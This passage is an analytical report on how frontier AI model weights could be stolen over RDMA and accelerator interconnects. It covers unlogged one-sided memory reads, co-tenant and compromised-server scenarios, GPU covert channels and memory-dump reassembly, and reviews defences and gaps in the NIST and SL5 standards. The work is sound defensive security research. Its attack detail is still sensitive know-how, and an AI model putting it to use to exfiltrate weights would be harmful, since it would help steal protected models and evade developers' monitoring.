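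Jain and colleagues describe NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a single rack of accelerators joined by NVLink, as the largest domain that confidential computing protects. They say the protection does not extend to InfiniBand or Ethernet traffic between racks. If a model spans several machines, one machine without confidential computing is enough to break the protection. NVIDIA may relax these limits in later products.

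The gap matters less for serving than for training. During serving, a model that fits in one rack can keep most of its traffic on encrypted NVLink. Training may send slices of the weights across the fabric between racks, and those slices need separate encryption, such as IPsec or TSS.

Confidential computing might also stop some RDMA reads at the target. Its access controls apply to HBM, so a network card outside the protected domain should not be able to read weights there directly. But this could block the direct path between network card and GPU that makes training fast. If the operator admits the card to the domain to restore that path, the security of the weights again depends partly on the card's checks. This is an inference from the general design, and details will vary between products.

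Jain and colleagues cite extra delays of about 10 to 20 per cent from confidential computing and say most inference runs without it as a result. Thiergart and colleagues point out two limits of current products: Blackwell's memory isolation relies on a protected environment in the server's main processor, not on the accelerator alone, and commercial vendors don't claim to withstand physical attacks. A state that can tamper with the hardware might therefore still get past these protections.

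### Weight Enclaves

The strictest form of segmentation among current proposals is the Weight Enclave in Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard. The SL5 network has no connection to outside networks, and each enclave is a zone inside it that is physically and logically separate from the rest.

In the earlier example, the co-tenant would be gone and the research job would run outside the enclave. Research that needs only the model's answers could get them through a controlled interface. In the draft, AI systems are also expected to write and run their own experiments, which would stay outside the enclave too, in confined environments with few privileges.

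Unlike ordinary partitions, enclaves also restrict which software can run next to the weights. Staff must test and cryptographically sign every program before it enters, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside. This should remove most of the ordinary processes from which an intruder could attack a neighbouring job. Approved programs, such as monitoring tools, could still run there, so an attacker might try to hide malicious code in one or exploit a flaw in it.

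The draft also tries to limit what a compromised server could do. It requires accelerators to verify one another's identity without relying on their host servers, and to be able to block those servers from reading protected memory. It requires encryption on the links between accelerators too. But commercial accelerators do not yet meet all of these requirements, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that new hardware security features take years to develop.

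The ban on interactive coding could seriously burden researchers, who often find problems in a training run by trying small changes and looking at the results. Under the draft, even a short diagnostic program would need testing and a signature before it could run near the weights. Developers might therefore be tempted to define the enclave's boundary narrowly or approve code too quickly, and either would bring back some of the footholds the enclave is meant to remove.

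## When could the fabric be an attacker's best route?

The fabric could be an attacker's best route if the developer has closed the easier routes or watches them closely, but a machine the attacker controls can still read the weights through RDMA. The concern is most serious for a developer that guards its checkpoints well but lets the machines running a model read one another's memory. The other main reason for concern is stealth, since a one-sided read leaves no record in the target's ordinary logs.

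Four situations come closest to meeting these conditions. Nobody appears to have published probabilities for them, so judgements of their likelihood have to rely on researchers' accounts of how operators run clusters.

### Serving a model on rented machines

A developer that serves its model from a cloud operator's data centre may share a fabric with other customers. Jain and colleagues, who designed CloakLM to disguise how weights are laid out in accelerator memory, argue that this makes serving a high-risk phase. Developers tend to train on a few tightly managed clusters but serve from many rented ones. A finished model's weights also stay unchanged in memory while the service runs, so an intruder who can read only a little at a time can collect them over many reads.

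A co-tenant could steal weights through RDMA only if the operator's segmentation failed, the developer's software exposed the weights for reading, and the co-tenant had a usable connection and key. Zhu and colleagues describe a further possible failure involving the IOMMU, a hardware unit that servers can use to restrict which memory each device may access. Weak enforcement can let a device reach memory outside its tenant's area. This is mainly a danger when two tenants share one server, and Jain and colleagues say large-scale serving typically uses whole servers because the models need so much memory.

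At least one large operator, Google, has decided that standard RDMA doesn't suit its shared data centres. *1RMA* (2020) presents a redesign of remote memory access that moves some of the network card's functions into software. The redesign was partly meant to make performance more predictable, so it is only weak evidence that Google was worried about theft.

A co-tenant seems unlikely to steal weights over RDMA where the operator enforces segmentation in its switches, as Oracle does. Smaller or newer operators may be less careful, but there seem to be no public figures on how often segmentation fails.

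### A low-trust job beside a valuable model

A developer with a cluster to itself can face a similar problem, because its best model may share a fabric with research experiments, outside software or programs written by AI agents. The developer probably reviews these jobs less carefully, so they may be easier to break into.

The risk is greatest if the low-trust job shares a server and a network card with something connected to the model. In NeVerMore, Taranov and colleagues showed that an ordinary user in this position could add requests to someone else's connection. Xing and colleagues tested a similar attack, in which the attacker created a connection and pointed it at the victim's queue pair on a server without negotiating with that server. The server accepted the requests. But they report unauthorised changes to memory, so their test is also better evidence of sabotage than of theft.

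Jobs can even share a single accelerator. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one GPU into instances that are supposed to be fully separate. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) found that the instances still shared a small cache of recent address translations. A program in one instance could send signals to another instance by competing for space in that cache. On a commercial cloud, this method carried up to 31 kilobits per second with about 99.8 per cent accuracy.

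This kind of leak is a poor way to steal a large model. It is a covert channel, so it needs a cooperating program on the victim's side that can already read the data. Even a copy compressed to 125 gigabytes would take just over a year to send at that speed. A GPU running a frontier model is also unlikely to have room for another job.

A low-trust job on separate servers in the same partition as the model is probably a more realistic danger than a co-tenant crossing a cloud operator's boundary, since many companies trust their own jobs more than they trust strangers. The developer would only have to leave the job and the model in one partition, perhaps to make it easy to move accelerators between jobs. An intruder in that job would still need a usable connection, a key and readable weights.

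### When live memory is the weakest point

A developer can encrypt its checkpoints and require several people to approve access to them, but it can't protect weights in use the same way. An accelerator reads those weights from HBM every time it runs the model, and Jain and colleagues say that encrypting HBM would slow each read prohibitively. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), confidential computing encrypts ordinary system memory but not HBM. As developers get better at protecting stored files, the copy in live memory may become the easiest to steal.

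The fabric becomes an attacker's best route when protection is strong in most places but fails in one. If every host is well protected, the attacker will struggle to get the foothold that an RDMA attack requires.

Suppose the model is again split evenly across 16 servers, and the storage system lets each server load only its own part. To get the whole model by conventional means, an intruder with administrator rights on one server would have to break into the other 15 or defeat the storage controls. If the other servers have given this one keys to read their weights, the fabric is a much shorter route.

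This is the strongest case for concern because it requires only one compromised server and a risky choice in the developer's software, even if every network card and switch works as designed.

How likely the fabric is to be an attacker's best route depends mostly on how the software moves data. Jain and colleagues write that RDMA networks between racks carry pieces of the model as well as intermediate results, so weights do cross the fabric in some serving systems. A developer can still avoid exposing them to remote reads, for example by having each server send its part to the servers that need it. Few developers have probably closed the easier routes thoroughly enough yet to make the fabric the best one left, so it may matter more as their other defences improve.

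### A state attacker who wants to stay hidden

A state might want to steal every new model a developer produces over several years, and so care more about staying undetected than about speed. RDMA could help such an attacker. *Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems* (Kornfeld Simpson, Szekeres and colleagues, 2020) lists "unauditable data-accesses" among the problems RDMA creates.

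The lack of a log on the target makes a theft harder to notice while it is happening and a break-in harder to investigate afterwards. Even a developer that found the intruder might be unable to tell whether the weights had been stolen, and so might not know whether to warn its government or change its plans for releasing the model. Zhu and colleagues raise a similar concern, that an attacker with a stolen key could copy data at high speed without detection.

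But the attacker's other steps, from breaking in to sending the copy out, may still leave traces.

States will also have easier options for some time. In May 2025, the group that Thiergart co-leads aimed to make SL5 available to US developers within three years. Until then, an RDMA attack would appeal most to a state that already had an intruder inside a well-monitored cluster and didn't want to risk a second break-in.

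### What the fabric can still show

Xing and colleagues point out that software still sets up and closes RDMA connections. A server can therefore record which machines connected to it, even if it can't record what they read. Bedrock monitors connection set-up and closing from inside the operating system, which lengthened set-up only from 7.04 to 7.11 milliseconds.

Such a record would help against an outsider who opened a new connection from an unfamiliar machine. It would help less if the intruder controlled the server that keeps the record and could alter it. It would not reveal an intruder on a machine that belongs to the job, because that machine already has the connections it needs.

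In a busy training cluster, a theft could easily go unnoticed in traffic-counter totals. A 400-gigabit card running at half capacity moves about 2,160 terabytes a day, so reading a one-terabyte model through it would add less than 0.05 per cent to that day's traffic.

The theft might be easier to detect on a server that only runs a finished model. Jain and colleagues measured traffic on PCIe, the internal bus that connects the GPU to the rest of the server. Traffic peaked at 6 of a possible 32 gigabytes per second while the weights were loading, and was well below capacity afterwards. An RDMA read of HBM would normally cross a bus like this to reach the network card, so a long transfer could stand out. Their tests used small models, though, and a model split across many servers would generate more routine traffic. CloakLM also fills the idle bandwidth with dummy traffic to hinder eavesdroppers,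 which could make a theft harder for the developer to detect.

The type of request can be more informative than the volume. Some cards count incoming reads separately. If the machines in a job exchange data only by writing into one another's buffers, even a small number of incoming reads would be suspicious.

Bedrock's log of requests in the switch gives more detail. In tests with 25-gigabit cards, one processor core could receive the log. An AI cluster would produce far more entries. A 400-gigabit card running at full capacity with one-megabyte requests would generate 50,000 entries a second, and 10,000 such cards would generate 500 million a second.

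Software would have to find the theft among those entries. Bedrock did this in tests against a different attack, the timing attack from *Pythia*. That attack guessed a victim's memory use with about 97 per cent accuracy until detection software recognised the attacker's unusual pattern of reads and the switch blocked them. A thief copying weights might produce no such pattern, because a machine that fetches layers in order can look like any other machine in the job. Defenders would have a better chance if they knew which parts of the model each machine needs and raised an alarm when a machine began to read other parts.

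### What CloakLM tested

The CloakLM paper by Jain and colleagues makes the most direct published link between fabric access and weight theft. The dangers it lists include "improperly segmented RDMA regions", which a co-tenant might reach, and GPUs that share a fabric with the model but are not part of the service. It assumes that the server running the model, including its operating system and drivers, is trustworthy, so it excludes an intruder with administrator rights on that server. It leaves training for future work.

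The paper considers three kinds of attacker and relies mainly on earlier research to show that each is a real threat. For physical attacks, it cites Hermes, a 2021 attack that rebuilt neural networks from recorded PCIe traffic.

| Attacker | Main earlier work cited | What that work did | What Jain and colleagues tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A co-tenant or another host | Zhang and colleagues | Copied a GPU's memory using a modified driver on its own host | A memory dump using the same technique |
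| An unrelated GPU on the same fabric | Rothenberger and colleagues | Attacked general RDMA applications | Nothing |
| Someone with physical access to the server | Hermes | Rebuilt neural networks from recorded PCIe traffic | A software emulation of that attack |

The evidence for the second attacker is the weakest. ReDMArk does not appear to include tests on GPUs, and Taranov and Rothenberger don't mention GPU memory in any of the six attacks they list with its code. Jain and colleagues cite ReDMArk for the case of a GPU on the same NVLink network as the model, but its findings about RDMA don't apply to NVLink.

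*NVBleed* (2025) found that activity on the NVLink connections between GPUs leaks information, partly through variations in timing. This is different from reading another GPU's memory. Jain and colleagues say timing attacks of this general kind reveal only coarse properties, such as a model's size or architecture.

The first row has a problem too. Jain and colleagues attribute the memory dump to a host with no access to the victim's machine. But Zhang and colleagues made theirs by adding a function to NVIDIA's driver on the machine that contained the GPU, to study how the GPU organises its memory. Someone who can replace that driver already controls the machine, the kind of compromise that Jain and colleagues exclude.

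The experiments used L40S GPUs with 46 gigabytes of memory and models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. The L40S has no NVLink, so the experiments could not have tested an attack over it. In the memory-dump test, the attacker knew the model's architecture and had at least one correct output to check against. The attacker divided the copied memory into continuous blocks and tried different orders until the rebuilt model gave that output. This recovered up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours without CloakLM, but the attacker could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time with it.

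In the PCIe test, the team had no hardware for intercepting traffic, so it recorded the transfers in software and generated the packets an eavesdropper would have seen. The attack fully recovered a small image-type network that sorts inputs into two classes. When CloakLM shuffled the layers, the recovered network's accuracy fell from about 90 to 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

None of this demonstrates an RDMA attack, but the memory dump does support the concern that a thief may not need the developer's own records to reassemble a model. Serving software tends to put weights in large continuous blocks and in a predictable order, so the raw contents of memory reveal much of the model's structure. But 11 gigabytes is only about one-ninetieth of a one-terabyte model, and trying different orders gets much harder as the number of pieces grows.

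CloakLM might also protect less well against RDMA than against the attacks it was tested against. Its main protection against memory dumps is to scatter the weights across physical memory. But the network card translates the program's addresses into physical ones, so it would collect the scattered pieces and return them in order. CloakLM also shuffles whole layers, which would still hinder a thief somewhat, but each layer's weights could arrive intact. This is an inference from how RDMA works, and Jain and colleagues did not test it.

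### The Lava Labs ranking

A Lava Labs report ranks "network and interconnect vulnerabilities" second among ten risks to AI data centres, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*. Firmware and hardware compromise ranks first, unsafe separation of tenants third and the management plane fourth. Lava Labs says that fabrics such as InfiniBand, RoCE and NVLink are often unencrypted and poorly monitored, and that weak isolation can help an attacker move through a cluster.

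The order mainly reflects how severe the damage could be. Lava Labs puts the fabric near the top because an attack there would happen below the operating system, be hard to detect and could affect a whole cluster. Insecure handling of data and files is only seventh, although a stolen checkpoint would give a thief the whole model. The ranking covers harm to data centres in general, so it doesn't show which route a weight thief is most likely to take. Lava Labs also rates the likelihood of each risk, but SecurityWeek doesn't report those ratings.

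SecurityWeek cites no incidents or measurements for the ranking. It doesn't say who funds Lava Labs or whether it sells products that address these risks, which would give the company a reason to emphasise them. The article ends by promoting a conference on AI risk. The ranking is reasonable evidence that some security specialists worry about weakly isolated fabrics, but it adds little evidence that anyone could steal a model through one.

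## Why do security frameworks for AI developers say so little about the interconnect?

Some frameworks do cover the interconnect. The draft SL5 standard requires encryption on the links between accelerators, and a July 2026 draft from the US standards agency NIST describes RDMA, InfiniBand, RoCE and NVLink as basic parts of an AI data centre. But neither draft lists RDMA memory attacks as a threat or tells developers to check which memory their machines let one another read over RDMA. The best-documented reason is that standards for AI clusters are new and unfinished. They are mostly based on older standards for supercomputers and ordinary data centres.

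### What the main documents contain

"Interconnect" can mean the links between accelerators, such as NVLink, or the back-end network that carries RDMA traffic between servers. A document can cover one thoroughly and omit the other.

Most of the relevant documents build on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Each control has a short label, such as SC-7 for protecting a network's boundaries. An organisation can adapt the catalogue to a particular kind of system by writing an overlay, which adds guidance to some controls and leaves the rest as they are. The SL5 standard is an overlay.

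Three other NIST publications deal with large computing clusters. *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides a supercomputer into zones and analyses the threats to it. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft overlay for such systems, and NIST published the final version (NIST, 2026) on 4 May 2026. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) extends this work to AI data centres. NIST published it as a draft on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. No final version seems to have appeared.

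| Document | Version | What it contains on the interconnect |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's report on protecting weights | Final, 2024 | No separate entry for RDMA memory attacks among 38 attack vectors |
| Guo and colleagues, SP 800-223 | Final, February 2024 | High-speed networks between compute nodes, as part of the computing zone |
| NIST, SP 800-234 | Final, May 2026 | In the May 2025 draft, added guidance on encrypting data in transit, but none on network boundaries |
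| Guo and Tomlinson, SP 800-239 | Draft, July 2026 | Descriptions of RDMA, InfiniBand, RoCE and NVLink, but no RDMA memory attack among the threats |
| Thiergart and colleagues, SL5 standard | Draft 0.1, March 2026 | Compulsory encryption on links between accelerators, but no mention of RDMA, InfiniBand or RoCE |

The table covers technical standards and guidance. It leaves out the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it does not show how much those documents say about the interconnect.

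### NIST's draft on AI data centres

Guo and Tomlinson explain that AI clusters need RDMA for the constant exchange of data in training. Their draft mentions cost, compatibility with existing equipment and performance isolation (keeping one tenant's traffic from slowing another's) as factors in choosing a network, but not security.

The draft groups threats and challenges under 14 headings, from malicious prompts to faulty chips. Several of them come close to an RDMA memory attack:

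- An attacker could escape from a container or virtual machine into the host or adjacent memory, or exploit virtualised networking to intercept training data.
- Tenants who share computing, storage and networks could suffer data leaks and side-channel attacks.
- Malicious firmware in a network card could bypass security controls in the operating system.
- A GPU that does not clear its memory after a job could expose sensitive data to the next tenant.

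None of these describes one machine reading another's memory through a network card that is working as designed.

Guo and Tomlinson considered laboratory attacks as well as ones that criminals have already used. They cite GPUHammer, a 2025 attack that corrupts data in GPU memory and can badly reduce a model's accuracy. The draft's 50 references do not include ReDMArk or NeVerMore, which are both older than GPUHammer, and its references for RDMA and InfiniBand are Wikipedia articles. This suggests that Guo and Tomlinson overlooked the research on RDMA attacks, although they may have known of it and judged it less important.

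The omission also affects the remedies. Guo and Tomlinson recommend zero trust, which requires every user, device, application and workflow to continually prove its identity and permissions. They write that this prevents an attacker from stealing a model even if one component is compromised. This claim is too optimistic for RDMA as clusters commonly use it, because a compromised machine may already hold valid keys to the memory of other machines in the same job.

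To apply zero trust to the fabric, a developer would have to authenticate RDMA traffic and limit which parts of the model each machine may read. The draft discusses neither. It recommends monitoring how processes communicate inside the cluster, which could include RDMA, but does not explain how an operator would observe one-sided reads.

The draft's advice on confidential computing has a similar problem. Guo and Tomlinson write that the technology keeps data encrypted and isolated from operators, operating systems and hackers. On current NVIDIA systems, though, weights in HBM are isolated but not encrypted, and the protection does not cover traffic between racks. A reader of the draft could easily conclude that confidential computing protects a whole training cluster.

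### The supercomputing overlay

The draft of SP 800-234 covers 287 controls from NIST's moderate baseline, a standard set for systems where a breach would do serious but not severe damage. Guo and colleagues added guidance or discussion to 60 controls. These include SC-8 and SC-8(1), which protect data in transit, and AC-4, which governs where information may travel. For the zone that contains the compute nodes, they also added guidance to SC-4, which is meant to stop information leaking through shared resources.

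The overlay adds nothing to SC-7, on network boundaries, or to IA-3, on authenticating devices. Both controls still apply, so an operator that follows the overlay must protect its boundaries and authenticate devices. But the overlay gives no extra advice on doing this on a fabric where one machine can read another's memory directly.

The overlay may also be too weak a starting point for protecting a frontier model. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends building AI guidance on NIST's high-impact baseline instead of the moderate one. Guo and colleagues note that a system with several tenants may need its own overlay. A developer that rents part of a shared cluster would therefore need more guidance on the additional risk from co-tenants.

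### What SC-8(1) requires

The clearest requirement for the interconnect is control SC-8(1) in the draft SL5 standard. Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators in Weight Enclaves, the isolated zones for systems that handle the weights, to protect all data sent over chip-to-chip interconnects with cryptography that prevents eavesdropping and detects changes to the data. Their examples of these interconnects are NVLink, UALink (an open standard for connecting accelerators) and custom fabrics.

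SC-8(1) also requires encryption between facilities. Traffic must pass through at least two encryptors from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data.

Another requirement is that the host server can pass data along but should never see it in readable form. Data must arrive at the accelerator encrypted, and the accelerator must block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting it. The accelerator must then encrypt the data again before restoring the host's access.

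It is unclear whether SC-8(1) covers RDMA networks between servers in the same facility. "Custom fabrics" might include them, but NVLink and UALink connect accelerators directly, while an RDMA network passes data through network cards and switches. The rule on traffic between facilities does not apply, because this traffic stays inside one facility.

There are two good arguments that the control applies anyway. The SL5 draft adds to NIST's original controls rather than replacing them, and the original SC-8(1) requires encryption "during transmission" without limiting it to one kind of network. The rule about the host server may also cover RDMA, because a network card normally connects to the accelerator through the server's internal bus. The accelerator would then probably have to encrypt weights before sending them through the card. Both arguments are inferences, and a developer could reasonably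 read the control more narrowly.

### Controls on access to accelerator memory

Encryption in transit would not stop an authorised machine from requesting weights. Two other SL5 controls are more useful against that kind of attack.

SC-49 requires an accelerator to stop its host from reading sensitive memory through direct memory access (DMA) or any other mechanism. The accelerator must control this restriction itself, so that even a host administrator cannot remove it. A network card uses DMA to carry out an RDMA read of accelerator memory. If the accelerator treated the card as part of the host, it would refuse the read.

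IA-3 requires accelerators to authenticate one another, without relying on their hosts, before they exchange data. An intruder with administrator rights on one server might then be unable to use that server's RDMA keys to read weights from other servers. The intruder could still try to make the server's own accelerators request the weights. The draft addresses this by allowing accelerators to run only signed code.

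Signed code may not be enough. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine individually approved operations into a sequence that leaks data, and that current products have no mechanism to prevent this. They suggest that firmware could check the order of operations, or that developers could run only larger, fixed blocks of code that they have verified not to leak data. It is still unclear whether either would work for normal training and research.

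Most of these hardware requirements apply to accelerators. The draft tells developers to write memory isolation, encryption and tamper protection into their accelerator contracts before the manufacturer completes the chip's design. It has no matching list for network cards or switches, whose firmware comes under general supply-chain rules and other security frameworks.

Thiergart and colleagues cite CNSSI 1253, a US standard for national security systems, as requiring approved cryptography on all components that support it. That wording could exempt InfiniBand network cards and switches that can't encrypt their traffic. A developer aiming for SL5 would have to check for encryption support when buying equipment, because changing the settings later can't make up for missing encryption hardware.

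### Where common standards expect to inspect traffic

The Foundation for American Innovation examined widely used security standards, including NIST SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, and found that they were not designed for AI training. The standards assume that defenders have places where they can inspect traffic and enforce rules, but the Foundation says these places "simply don't exist in accelerator fabrics".

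In an ordinary data centre, a firewall can inspect traffic as it enters or leaves and block anything suspicious. Most traffic in a training cluster moves between machines inside it, so it never reaches that firewall. Adding firewalls between the machines would be difficult because they would have to inspect a huge volume of traffic without noticeably delaying the training job. For example, 10,000 network cards running at 400 gigabits per second could send 4 petabits per second in total.

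The Foundation's wording is slightly too strong for RDMA fabrics. Operators can use switches to control which machines communicate, but they generally have nowhere to control what an authorised machine reads. Bedrock's switch did restrict such reads in a small laboratory test.

Responding to an attack is also harder than common standards assume. A security team might normally disconnect a suspicious server while investigating, but in a training cluster, disconnecting one machine can stop a job that uses thousands of accelerators. The Foundation notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates these decisions. Developers need to decide in advance what evidence would justify stopping a run.

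### The standards are new and draw on older ones

The simplest explanation for the thin coverage is that suitable standards do not exist yet, and the Foundation's findings support this. Guo and Tomlinson say that AI data centres lack established security standards, guidelines and best practices, and they present their draft as preparation for future guidelines. Thiergart and colleagues say that their first version covers only measures that developers must plan years ahead, and that SL5 will need many more.

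This explains some omissions better than others. Operators can partition an existing fabric without waiting years, so a document about long-term planning can reasonably leave partitioning out. But network cards and switches with strong encryption may take years to design and buy, so they seem to belong in the SL5 draft alongside the requirements for accelerators.

Supercomputing has also influenced these frameworks. NIST based its work on AI data centres on its earlier analysis of supercomputers. The contributors to SP 800-234 include staff from US national laboratories, NASA and the Defense Department's supercomputing programme. According to Oracle, InfiniBand's designers also assumed a single trusted administration.

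This history may have led NIST to overlook RDMA attacks. That is an inference, but the method of the latest draft makes it plausible. Guo and Tomlinson looked mainly for differences between AI data centres and supercomputers. Both use RDMA, so its weaknesses would not stand out. A comparison of equipment could also miss changes in the value of the data in memory and the resources of the people who might want to steal it.

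### General controls cover part of the problem

A standard does not need to name every technology it protects. SC-7 applies to an InfiniBand fabric even if the text never mentions InfiniBand. NIST documents these general requirements clearly. The writers may have left out RDMA because they thought the general requirements were enough, but that explanation is an inference.

The table shows how four of NIST's controls would apply to an RDMA read if the operator had implemented each one properly on the back-end fabric.

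| Control | Effect on a machine outside the job | Effect on a compromised machine in the job |
|---|---|---|
| SC-7, network boundaries | Can block its requests | None, if the machine is inside the boundary |
| AC-4, information flow | Can block routes between jobs | Helps only if the rules limit what each machine may read |
| IA-3, device authentication | Can keep an unknown machine off the fabric | None, because the machine has a valid identity |
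| SC-8(1), encryption in transit | Can stop eavesdropping and many forged requests | None, because the machine is meant to receive readable data |

The weak point is again a compromised machine inside the job. AC-4 could help, but a developer would first have to recognise RDMA reads as an information flow that needs its own rules.

Operators also have considerable freedom in applying these controls. SC-7 requires monitoring at the outer boundary and at "key" internal interfaces, but the operator decides which ones are key. NIST accepts that authenticating devices at scale is difficult and allows an organisation to limit IA-3 to certain devices. A developer might apply both controls carefully to its office and front-end networks but do much less on the back-end fabric, and an auditor unfamiliar with RDMA might not object.

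### The cloud provider controls only part of the fabric

Developers that rent their clusters may expect the cloud provider to protect the network. Guo and Tomlinson describe a similar division, in which model owners need to protect their weights and infrastructure operators must protect the data centre from malicious code and attacks by tenants. This division may have kept RDMA out of developers' frameworks, but that is an inference.

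The provider usually controls the switches and partitions, but that is a weak reason for leaving RDMA out, because the developer's software determines which memory is registered and whether other machines may read it.

The explanation does not apply when a developer owns its cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation limited its analysis to data centres with one owner and one tenant, and it still found no suitable standard for the interconnect.

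A contract could clarify who is responsible for what. The provider could promise to enforce partitions in its switches and report attempts to cross them, while the developer could take responsibility for registered memory, keys and permissions. Without such an agreement, each side could assume the other was securing RDMA.

### Broad goals and confidential plans

Frameworks often state which attackers a developer should be able to stop and leave the techniques to internal plans. RAND defines its security levels this way, and Anthropic describes the protection it expects from ASL-3 in similar terms. Outsiders usually don't know whether those plans deal with RDMA.

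There is a good case for setting broad goals instead of listing specific attacks. A list can become outdated, and a developer might defend against everything on it and still miss a new attack. A broad goal also lets developers choose measures that work against many attack routes at once, such as Anthropic's limits on outbound data.

Outsiders can't tell from a public framework whether a developer has considered the fabric. A company that had examined every region of registered memory could state the same goal as one that had never looked. The Foundation says that without a suitable standard, developers are left to either treat their clusters as ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls. Public frameworks give little indication of which they have done.

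Developers may also leave out details to avoid helping attackers. Anthropic does not publish its bandwidth limits, and partition settings or firmware versions could be similarly useful to an intruder. Confidentiality plausibly explains the absence of those details, but extending that explanation to the omission of RDMA as a whole is an inference.

Confidentiality does not justify leaving out the risk itself, because researchers published the main RDMA attacks several years ago and a framework would reveal very little by mentioning them. The SL5 draft also shows that a public document can require protection for the interconnect without describing any company's defences. Its acknowledgements include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, although Thiergart and colleagues caution that this does not mean those people endorse everything in it. Confidentiality also cannot explain the omission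 from NIST's public guidance, which does not describe a particular company's cluster.

### No known theft, and the cost of encryption

Public incidents often influence what writers include in security guidance. Guo and Tomlinson illustrate software supply-chain threats with a malicious package that targeted users of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework, in December 2022. They have no comparable RDMA case to cite, because no publicly known theft of weights appears to have used an RDMA memory attack. This may be one reason they say little about the interconnect, though that is an inference.

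The lack of publicly reported incidents can be only part of the explanation. The draft includes GPUHammer, a laboratory demonstration, and the SL5 draft contains expensive defences against attacks that no AI developer has publicly reported. Waiting for an incident is a poor policy for RDMA in particular, because a successful read may leave too little evidence for anyone to identify the method.

The concern that encryption slows performance is better documented. NVIDIA has attributed InfiniBand's lack of encryption to the need for speed, and Guo and colleagues designed their supercomputing overlay to avoid sacrificing performance. One can reasonably infer that such concerns discouraged strict requirements for the fabric, though neither source gives this as the reason other frameworks omit the fabric.

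Newer designs suggest that engineers now consider encryption compatible with fast links between accelerators. The UALink Consortium's *UALink 1.0 White Paper* (2025) lists end-to-end encryption and authentication among the standard's features. The standard also aims for less than a microsecond between a request and its response. UALink is designed for one to four racks and up to about 1,000 endpoints, so it would not replace a fabric that joins tens of thousands of accelerators. The white paper states design goals and does not measure how encryption affects training.

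Concern about network speed also cannot explain why frameworks omit measures that do not slow the network. A developer can list which memory regions its software registers and remove read permission where the software does not need it. This takes engineers' time but does not require encrypting network traffic.

### When the omission is reasonable

RDMA should not be a high priority in a security framework for a developer whose checkpoints are still loosely controlled. RAND's 2024 list covers the full range of ways to steal weights, so RDMA attacks could reasonably appear in it as an example of a broader category. A short public framework can also leave out the interconnect if an internal plan covers it and someone independent checks that plan.

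Omitting the interconnect matters when a framework sets a goal that its general controls can't meet. If a developer claims that stealing one server's credentials won't expose the whole model, it needs to know whether that server can read weights from other servers. A developer that claims to withstand a state's top-priority operations also needs to address RDMA, because those attackers have the resources to look for neglected routes.

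By this test, the July 2026 NIST draft has a real gap. It is about AI data centres, explains that they depend on RDMA, and recommends remedies that may not work on the fabric. NIST also intends to build later guidelines on it, and these could repeat the omission. NIST could correct this in the final version by briefly describing RDMA memory attacks and warning that zero trust and confidential computing may not cover the back-end fabric by default.

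The gap in the SL5 draft is narrower. Its controls on accelerator memory might prevent the most worrying RDMA reads, but a developer has to infer this from several requirements. Thiergart and colleagues could remove the ambiguity by stating that SC-8(1) covers RDMA networks between servers and that SC-49 covers requests arriving through a network card. They could also add network cards and switches to the equipment that developers must specify before the hardware is designed.

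A framework for less demanding security levels could simply require developers to record which machines can read memory that contains weights, and to justify each machine's access. That requirement would apply to InfiniBand, RoCE and any later technology that works the same way. It would also cover a compromised machine in the job, which the usual segmentation and encryption controls mostly miss.
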